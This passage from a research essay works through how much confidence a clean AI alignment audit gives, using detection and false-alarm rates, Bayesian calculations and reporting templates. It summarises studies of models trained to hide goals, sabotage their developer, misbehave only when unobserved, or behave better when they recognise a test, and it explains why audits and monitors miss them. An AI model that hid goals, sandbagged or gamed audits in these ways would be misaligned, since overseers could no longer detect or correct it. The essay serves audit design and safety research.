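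In another respect the task is harder than a real search for a specified target. The AuditBench agent has to think of the behaviour as well as find it, whereas auditors with a specified target already know what to test for. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often saw the relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. Another of Anthropic's agents is told which behaviour to look for and designs a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test correctly distinguished models that had the behaviour from models that didn't, and most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

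AuditBench also can't provide a false-alarm rate, because it contains no clean models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, two of which were clean. The other three would sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and had not been trained to hide it. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

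The researcher classified all five models correctly, giving each saboteur a probability of sabotage above 97% and each benign model one below 50%. The automated agent alone identified only one of the three saboteurs in its overall report and average scores. In its notes on individual transcripts, it had almost always flagged the sabotage by the other two, but those warnings were lost in the averages because all five models misbehaved in minor ways. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. The detection rate for the same transcripts therefore depended on who read them and how.

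The samples are too small to estimate either rate precisely. An auditor with a detection rate of 37% would succeed three times out of three about one time in twenty, and an auditor with a false-alarm rate of 78% would clear both benign models about as often. The false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as an alarm. The researcher saw some warning signs in the benign models, which he would have followed up in a real audit, so a stricter auditor might have flagged them too.

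### When benign models also trip the alarm

Until now, a search for an absent target has always found nothing, because searchers checked every apparent find. In an audit, checking may not settle the matter. Let q₁ be the probability that one run raises an alarm if the behaviour is present, and q₀ the probability that it raises one if the behaviour is absent. After n independent runs without an alarm, Kaur gives

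likelihood ratio of a null result = [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n

If q₀ is zero, this ratio is the miss probability, (1 − q₁)^n. Otherwise the ratio is closer to 1, because a clean model can also fail the audit, which makes passing weaker evidence that the model is clean. The table shows the effect of one run without an alarm in the running example, with q₁ fixed at 0.9.

| Alarm rate if absent (q₀) | Likelihood ratio | Equivalent coverage | Confidence of absence |
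|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 97.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 2.20 | 97.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 95.2% |
| 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 85.7% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 80.0% |

A few false alarms barely weaken a null result, but an audit that flags nearly every model provides almost no evidence when it doesn't flag one. Developers who report only how often their attacks succeed are reporting q₁, and Kaur points out that q₁ alone can't distinguish the first row from the last. Telling them apart also requires trying the same attacks on models known to be acceptable.

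Even a low false-alarm rate can produce false alarms when there are many runs. If q₀ is 0.1, only 59% of clean models get through five runs without an alarm. An auditor therefore needs a way to weigh mixed results. If the runs are independent, each alarm multiplies the odds of presence by q₁/q₀, and each run without an alarm multiplies them by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). With q₁ at 0.9 and q₀ at 0.1, one alarm in five runs would leave the running example at 99.97% confidence of absence, because a model with the behaviour should have set off four or five alarms.

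Kaur derives a similar result for fixed lists of prompts. Suppose an unsafe model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.5%. Finding one harmful answer in 520 prompts still reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of about seven, because an unsafe model would give about five on average.

This arithmetic works for counts but doesn't account for the content of the transcripts. Thousands of harmless transcripts don't cancel out one in which a model writes that it intends to sabotage its developer, as happened in Treutlein's test. Auditors should use the formula for alarms that are still ambiguous after someone has read the transcripts.

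### Rare behaviours and related prompts

Some behaviours appear in only a tiny share of conversations. For a fixed list of prompts, q₁ is then the rate at which the behaviour appears, and the number of clean responses needed is inversely proportional to q₁. Kaur mostly compares an unsafe model with an acceptable one that misbehaves half as often. The table also includes the stricter comparison used for most targets in earlier sections, in which an acceptable model never misbehaves.

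| Rate if the model is unsafe | Prompts for a tenfold fall in odds (acceptable model at half the rate) | Prompts for 99% confidence from p = 0.2 (half the rate) | Prompts for 99% confidence from p = 0.2 (acceptable model never does it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 458 | 637 | 320 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,602 | 6,413 | 3,208 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,049 | 64,172 | 32,087 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,514 | 641,761 | 320,881 |

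Kaur looked at eight widely used test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts, enough for every figure in the first row but none in the others. A model that gives harmful answers to 1 in 1,000 prompts would have a 59% chance of passing a popular suite of 520 prompts without a single harmful answer. For the rarest harms, Kaur recommends that developers stop asking for larger suites and rely on other kinds of evidence.

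Alternatively, an auditor can look for the behaviour in a way that makes it more likely to appear. In Kaur's illustration, one trial of a skilled campaign that raises an alarm on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts when the behaviour appears at a rate of 1 in 1,000. These rates are invented, and a real campaign would need positive controls to establish them. But the comparison shows why an auditor who suspects bias about AI regulation should ask about AI regulation instead of sending thousands of general questions.

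The figures in the table also assume that the prompts are independent. Authors of test suites often write many variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the rest. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between responses within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur calls this a rough correction, but related prompts always make a clean result more likely for an unsafe model.

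The same correction applies to the positive controls. AuditBench's 896 runs per tool cover only 14 behaviours, with 64 runs each, and success depends heavily on the behaviour. The standard error of the 35.5% would be 1.6 percentage points if the runs were independent. But if the correlation within a behaviour were 0.3, the 896 runs would be only as informative as about 45 independent ones, and the standard error would be 7 points. More runs on the same models would barely reduce it. Researchers need to plant more kinds of behaviour to learn how well the agent would do on a new hidden one.

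### Does the measured rate apply to real targets?

Sheshadri and colleagues give one reason why planted behaviours may be easier to find than real ones. Planting a behaviour through brief extra training changes a small part of a model's internals in ways researchers can often read. A behaviour that emerged gradually throughout training might leave a less obvious trace.

Their results show that the way a model acquired a behaviour can greatly affect how easily an audit finds it. All four versions of each model had the same behaviour, but the average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest training method to 22.2% for the hardest. The best tool succeeded in about 85% of runs on two of the versions and about 31% on the other two. On the hardest version, no tool beat the default agent by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which version most resembles a model that acquired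 a hidden goal by accident, so an auditor who assumes the best tool's 58.0% average could badly overestimate or underestimate the chance of detecting such a goal.

The saboteur test probably overstates detection because its targets made no effort to hide and sometimes sabotaged work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the researcher more chances to catch them. But the benign models were more erratic than the models Anthropic sells, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. Treutlein and colleagues think the automated agent would have caught all three by itself if it had compared them with the ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5.

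A detection rate can also change when researchers rebuild the same control. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, gave a different base model the same hidden goal as the model in the four-team game. Two techniques had revealed information about the goal in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model. Both rates were close to zero on the copy, where each technique was tested on 100 samples. The drop from 1.2% could easily be chance, since a technique with that true rate finds nothing in 100 samples 30% of the time. The drop from 11.4% is unlikely to be chance, because that rate should have produced about eleven detections.

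The background material given to an auditing model can also change how much misbehaviour an audit finds. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) describes runs of Petri on ordinary models in which this material was varied. Three other AI models scored the resulting conversations from 1 to 10 for several kinds of misbehaviour, including cheating on impossible coding tasks. In one pairing of auditor and audited model, the average cheating score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read records of earlier cheating tests. In another pairing, it fell from 4.8 to 1.3 when the auditor could draw on a real software project. Neither resource had a consistent effect on the two other behaviours in the study.

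These scores are not detection rates, and the models had no planted goals. But if changing the background material can shift a score that much, a detection rate measured with one set-up may not hold for another. Auditors should therefore run the positive controls with the exact configuration they will use on the model being audited.

### Models that recognise a test

According to Kaur, the detection rate measured on a positive control is too high if the audited model behaves differently when it recognises a test and the control does not. A null result is then weaker evidence of absence than the formula implies.

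Models now commonly recognise that they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal activity indicated that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that the assessment gives little or no indication of how the behaviour changed, or in which direction, so readers can't tell how far to adjust their confidence.

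A small experiment suggests that the change can be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line describing it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced the rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

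peralice calls the work tentative, and real audits don't announce themselves. But the difference between the two versions is just what would spoil a positive control. An auditor who had measured the effect on Fable 5.1 would have concluded that test awareness hardly matters. At a cheating rate of 34%, ten runs in a row without cheating would happen 1.6% of the time, so they would be strong evidence that the model doesn't cheat. At 7%, they would happen 48% of the time.

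Knowing that it is being tested doesn't always make a model look better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the model's success rate in opposite directions.

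A test may exaggerate ordinary carelessness because a model can fail by misunderstanding it, so a clean result would be stronger evidence than it seems. This helps little in a search for hidden goals, because a model that has them would have a reason to pass.

Detection rates may also fall as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before their release and tracks how easily a monitor, often another AI model, could catch a system doing something undesirable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected in May 2026.

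AISI's findings concern the monitoring of models at work, but auditors, like monitors, often rely on the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In the saboteur test, that reasoning contained an open statement of a hidden goal. If newer models reveal less in their reasoning, a detection rate measured on last year's controls will be too high for this year's audit. Auditors can reduce the problem by planting behaviours in a copy of the model they will examine, much as Treutlein and colleagues built their saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They would have to repeat the work for every new model, and they would still learn the detection rate only for the kinds of behaviour they thought to plant.

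## What confidence do illustrative audit numbers give?

Auditors who know how often they find planted behaviours can calculate how much a clean audit lowers the probability that a model has a hidden behaviour. The four calculations below are illustrations, not estimates for any real model. Each starts from a prior probability of 0.2 that the model has the hidden behaviour. Each also assumes that the auditor would recognise the behaviour on finding it and would never report it in a model that lacks it. A run is one complete investigation that starts afresh.

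### Independent runs at one known rate

Suppose runs are independent and each has a 35.5% chance of finding the behaviour if it is present. This is the average for AuditBench's default agent. Each clean run then adds a coverage of 0.44, multiplying the odds that the behaviour is present by 0.645. Confidence that it is absent passes 99% after 8 clean runs and 99.9% after 13.

| Prior probability of presence | Clean runs for 99% | Clean runs for 99.9% |
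|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 16 |

Starting at even odds rather than at 0.2 adds only three runs. Each additional nine of confidence, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about five more runs, so 99.99% confidence would take 18.

These low numbers depend on every run having the same chance of success, whatever the hidden behaviour is. But 35.5% is an average over easy and hard behaviours. If the model under audit has one of the hardest, the auditor should expect all eight runs to be clean.

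### Targets that differ in difficulty

Suppose instead that a present target is equally likely to be one of three types, which a run detects with probability 60/64, 17/64 or 1/16. These are the default agent's rates for Animal Welfare, Defer-To-Users and one of the Anti-AI Regulation models. The average rate is 42%. If every target had that rate, ten runs would all miss a present target with probability 0.004, and ten clean runs would give 99.9% confidence that the target is absent.

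With three types, the auditor has to calculate the miss probability for each and then take the average:

miss probability after ten runs = [(4/64)^10 + (47/64)^10 + (15/16)^10] / 3 = (0.000 + 0.046 + 0.524) / 3 = 0.19

Confidence of absence is therefore 95.5%. Reaching 99% takes 33 clean runs and reaching 99.9% takes 69, whereas calculating from the average rate would give only 6 and 11. The table shows where the remaining probability lies.

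| Clean runs | Absent | Present, found in 60/64 of runs | Present, found in 17/64 | Present, found in 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 87.4% | 0.5% | 5.3% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 90.8% | <0.1% | 3.0% | 6.2% |
| 10 | 95.5% | <0.1% | 0.4% | 4.2% |
| 33 | 99.0% | <0.1% | <0.1% | 1.0% |

The first run nearly eliminates the easiest type but makes the hardest type slightly more probable. After ten runs, the hardest type accounts for 92% of the remaining probability of presence. From then on, each additional nine of confidence takes about 36 runs instead of five, because each run has only a 1 in 16 chance of finding a target of that type.

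This result depends on the hardest type's share of present targets and its detection rate. If that type made up 10% of present targets instead of a third, with the other two sharing the rest equally, 99% confidence would take 16 clean runs and 99.9% would take 50. The detection rate of 1/16 is a weak estimate because it comes from one success in 16 runs on a single model. An auditor who began with a uniform prior for this rate and updated it on those 16 runs would need 31 clean runs for 99% confidence, about the same as before, but 134 instead of 69 for 99.9%, because the true rate could be well below 1/16.

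### Targets that no tool detects

Now suppose that 10% of present targets are undetectable with any of the auditor's tools, and that the three types share the other 90% equally. The miss probability after ten clean runs is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19, or 0.27, and confidence of absence is 93.7%. After 33 clean runs, confidence is 96.7%. More runs can't raise it above 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), which is 97.6%.

The 10% share is invented, and no number of clean runs can show whether it is right. The limit on confidence depends on this share. It would be 98.8% if the share were 5%, and 95.2% if the share were 20%.

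Researchers have built targets that defeat particular sets of tools. Anthropic trained a model that put bugs into code only after it had worked across several sessions with the same memory file, and the company's alignment audit did not detect this behaviour. The miss was less dangerous because Anthropic's staff did not use models in ways that would trigger the behaviour, and the company's monitoring of models at work did detect it. Repeating the audit without recreating the trigger conditions would not have helped.

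Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the responses. One, for instance, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. For each model, they also trained a control without the hidden behaviour. They tried ten known attacks, collecting 100 responses per attack from each model. The attacks produced the bad behaviour equally often in the models that had it and in the controls, so a clean result from any of these attacks would have been no evidence that a model lacked the hidden behaviour.

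Kane and colleagues separated the pairs by a different method. They trained each model further on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, changing only a small fraction of its parameters (the numbers that determine its responses). A model that already had the behaviour in hidden form learned it more readily than its control did. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the model they were built on. The auditor must have a behaviour in mind, but doesn't need to know what triggers it.

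In the illustration, a new tool of this kind would have to detect 60% of the formerly undetectable targets for 99% confidence to be possible even in principle. Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit, so nobody knows whether it could detect that many.

### How many positive controls a claim needs

The calculations so far derive the audit's detection probability from rates for single runs. Auditors can instead test the whole audit on planted cases and count how many it catches. That calculation doesn't use the number of runs in the audit.

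Let S be the audit's sensitivity, the probability that it detects a present target. Suppose that before any test the auditor considers every value of S from 0 to 1 equally likely. An audit with sensitivity S catches k of k planted cases with probability S^k. The updated density of S is therefore proportional to S^k, and since the area under S^k from 0 to 1 is 1/(k + 1), the density is (k + 1)S^k. The average sensitivity is

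∫ S × (k + 1)S^k dS = (k + 1)/(k + 2)

and the expected miss probability is what remains:

expected miss probability = 1/(k + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession, with planted cases in place of trials. In the running example, the prior odds of presence are 0.25. If the audit caught all k planted cases and the search finds nothing, the odds fall to 0.25/(k + 2). For 99% confidence of absence, the odds must be at most 1/99, so k + 2 must be at least 24.75 and the audit must have caught 23 of 23 planted cases. For 99.9%, k + 2 must be at least 249.75, so the audit must have caught 248 of 248.

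| Planted cases caught | Expected miss probability | Confidence of absence after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| No cases tested | 0.50 | 88.9% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.20 | 95.2% |
| 14 of 14 | 0.063 | 98.5% |
| 23 of 23 | 0.040 | 99.0% |
| 248 of 248 | 0.004 | 99.9% |

Treutlein and colleagues reported a record of three out of three for their saboteur test. AuditBench has 14 behaviours, so even an audit that caught one model with each behaviour would fall just short of supporting 99% confidence. Each additional nine (99.9%, then 99.99%) takes about ten times as many controls.

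If the audit misses f of n planted cases, the expected miss probability is (f + 1)/(n + 2). In the saboteur test, the automated agent alone identified one of three models, so the expected miss probability is 3/5 and the confidence of absence is 87.0%. An audit with one miss would need to catch 47 of 48 planted cases to give 99% confidence.

Anthropic's account of its own tests covers 19 planted cases, of which its audits caught 15:

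- one model, in the game with four teams, that its makers had trained hard to conceal its goal
- seven of ten models with instructions to behave oddly
- four of four subtly misaligned models
- the three saboteurs
- none of one in the latest test, with the memory file

The automated audit missed three models that behaved oddly. One of them was quietly doing poor research, which is easy to mistake for a lack of skill.

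A developer who quoted only the two most recent perfect records, seven of seven, could support 97.3% confidence, while all 19 cases together support 94.4%. Neither figure is reliable, because the tests used different methods on targets of very different difficulty. But the gap shows why readers need the complete list of controls, including the failures.

Failures on real models also count if they concern the same kind of target. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, which had missed some low-severity misbehaviour. METR also thought the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened the results.

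### What the count of controls assumes

The formula assumes that the planted cases are random draws from the same population as real targets. If the planted cases are easier to find than real hidden goals, or if many of them are versions of one behaviour, 23 of 23 supports less than 99%.

The choice of a uniform prior also matters when there are few controls. Under the updating rule that Winkler and colleagues use, the Jeffreys prior would give an expected miss probability of 0.5/(k + 1). Finding three of three controls would then support 97.0% confidence instead of 95.2%, and reaching 99% would take 12 controls instead of 23. Another common prior would give a miss probability of zero after a single success. An auditor should therefore state which prior produced the figure.

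The calculation needs the average miss probability rather than the kind of cautious bound that Winkler and colleagues warn against. After three successes on three controls, the 95% upper bound on the miss probability is 0.53, and an auditor who used it would report 88.4% confidence. That is slightly below the figure for an audit with no controls, even though the three successes are evidence that the audit works.

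Auditors should also check the controls. In the first version of AuditBench, some models often invented a reply from the user and continued the conversation alone. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled, traced it to an error in the training data and retrained the models. An auditor who noticed this fault could have suspected the model for the wrong reason. Kane and colleagues used only AuditBench models that clearly showed their planted behaviour. This avoids counting a failed planting as a missed detection, but it also removes the subtlest cases.

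The way researchers train a control can change how well a tool works on it, even if the control's behaviour stays the same. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, retrained 80 small models with a different method while keeping the hidden decision rule in each. One of their tools, the logit lens, shows which words a model's internal activity makes more likely. The lens tended to become better at revealing the rule in the models whose general knowledge and conversation improved most under retraining. In a separate set of 19 models with harmless quirks, the lens again worked better on models that kept more of the original model's general knowledge. Crude training can therefore make a tool look worse than it would be on a real target. It can also leave obvious traces that make other tools look better.

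### The four results together

| Illustration | Confidence of absence (p = 0.2) | Needed for 99% if p = 0.1 | If p = 0.2 | If p = 0.5 | Needed for 99.9% if p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known rate, 35.5% | 99.7% after 10 runs | 6 runs | 8 runs | 11 runs | 13 runs |
| Three types of target | 95.5% after 10 runs | 21 runs | 33 runs | 55 runs | 69 runs |
| Three types and a 10% undetectable share | 93.7% after 10 runs | Impossible (limit 98.9%) | Impossible (limit 97.6%) | Impossible (limit 90.9%) | Impossible |
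| Whole audit tested on controls | 95.2% after 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 controls | 23 of 23 | 97 of 97 | 248 of 248 |

With the same prior and the same ten clean runs, the chance that the behaviour is present ranges from 0.3% to 6.3%, depending only on the auditor's assumptions about which targets are hard to detect. This is a twentyfold difference. By comparison, moving the prior from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the odds of presence by nine.

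### More runs, a better tool or more controls

Suppose an auditor has finished ten clean runs with the default agent and can do a little more work. AuditBench's tool for generating many varied text completions found the hardest of the three types in 15 of 16 runs. The table assumes the tool is useless on the other two types.

| Further work, if it also finds nothing | Confidence if every target is detectable | Confidence if 10% are undetectable |
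|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| One more default run | 95.8% | 94.0% |
| Ten more default runs | 97.7% | 95.6% |
| One run with the tool | 99.4% | 97.0% |

One run with the tool raises the auditor's confidence above 99%, which would otherwise take 23 more default runs. Setting the tool's detection rate at 8/9, or 89%, to allow for the small sample still gives 99.1%. After that run, any target still present is most likely of the middle type, so the next run should use a tool that finds that type more often.

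An auditor who doesn't know the hidden behaviour can't know in advance which tool is best to add. One AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. The default agent rarely identified this behaviour, and none of the tools that read the model's internals helped. A tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The invented users said that they worked at Anthropic, which revealed what to test. An auditor can divide the runs among several different tools, although this would have helped little on the AuditBench models that were hardest to audit.

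More positive controls help the auditor estimate how likely the audit is to find a target, without changing that likelihood. After the audit finds three of three controls, the expected miss probability is 0.20, so a fourth control has an 80% chance of being found. Finding it would raise the supportable confidence from 95.2% to 96.0%, and missing it would lower that confidence to 92.3%. The expected miss probability, averaged over the two outcomes, is still 0.20.

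Controls are therefore a poor way to raise confidence in a weak audit. If present targets come in the three types, a ten-run audit with the default agent has a sensitivity of 81%. It would catch all of three random controls 53% of the time, so a perfect record on three is weak evidence of high sensitivity. It would catch all of 23 less than 1% of the time, but testing it on 23 controls would take 230 runs, compared with ten for the audit itself. An audit needs a sensitivity of 97% to have even a 50% chance of catching all 23.

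A missed control is useful because it shows what kind of target the audit overlooks. The best order is usually to plant a few varied cases, find a tool for those the audit misses, and then test the improved audit on new cases. Reusing the old cases would overstate the audit's sensitivity, because the auditor chose the tool to catch them.

### When benign models sometimes raise an alarm

Independent runs might again have a 35.5% detection rate, but also raise an alarm on a benign model 10% of the time. Each clean run would then multiply the odds of presence by 0.645/0.9, or 0.717, instead of 0.645. Reaching 99% confidence of absence would take 10 clean runs instead of 8, and 99.9% would take 17 instead of 13.

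The larger problem is that benign models often trigger false alarms. Only 35% of them would get through 10 runs without an alarm, and 17% would get through 17. An alarm multiplies the odds of presence by 0.355/0.1, or 3.55, which offsets the evidence from nearly four clean runs. With one alarm, 99% confidence takes 14 clean runs. An auditor would need about 19 or 20 runs on average, including those that raise alarms, to reach 99% confidence for a benign model. That is more than twice as many as without false alarms.

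This calculation assumes that the 35.5% includes all alarms on a model with the behaviour, including false alarms. If the 35.5% covers only genuine finds and false alarms add to it, the alarm rate for such a model rises to 42%. Eight clean runs are then enough again, although only 43% of benign models would produce them.

Real false-alarm rates can be much higher than 10%. When Anthropic audited its four subtly misaligned models, a brief review found highly concerning deception in all of them, but it also found milder concerning behaviour in all four baseline models. If any concerning behaviour had counted as an alarm, the audit would have flagged all eight models and given no evidence about which were misaligned. The auditors could tell the misaligned models from the baselines only by how serious the behaviour was.

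### What an audit report should state

A reader can redo these sums only if the audit report gives the inputs. Kaur looked at nine public documents from AI developers and found just one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly the trials depended on each other. Kaur proposes a template that developers would complete for each category of harm before citing a clean result. The table adapts this template to the example with three types of target and an undetectable share.

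| Input | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Three named types of hidden behaviour, plus others that the tools may not detect |
| Unit of effort | One investigation of 25,000 tokens, started afresh |
| Result | 10 runs, no alarms |
| Detection on positive controls | 60 of 64, 17 of 64 and 1 of 16 runs |
| Assumed shares of present targets | 30% for each type, 10% undetectable |
| Alarm rate on benign models | Assumed to be zero |
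| Dependence between runs | Assumed independent for each type |
| Likelihood ratio of the null result | 0.27 |

A reader multiplies their prior odds of presence by 0.27 to get the updated odds. Confidence of absence is then 98.6% for a prior probability of presence of 0.05, 93.7% for 0.2, and 78.7% for 0.5.

Readers may also disagree about the assumptions behind the ratio, so reporting the ratio alone isn't enough. Someone who thinks that 30% of present targets are undetectable, with the rest split equally among the three types, can recalculate the ratio as 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.19, or 0.43. With a prior of 0.2, that reader's confidence of absence is 90.2%. The report should therefore mark which entries are measurements (here, the detection counts) and which are judgements (here, the shares and the zero alarm rate).

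If auditors cannot measure how often benign models raise alarms, Kaur suggests stating an upper bound on that rate, which gives a cautious estimate of the evidence. The report should also list every positive control the auditors tried, how they made it and whether the audit caught it. Readers can then check the detection rates against the record for the whole audit. If the record supports only 95% and the calculation from single runs gives 99.9%, the auditor has to justify the higher figure.
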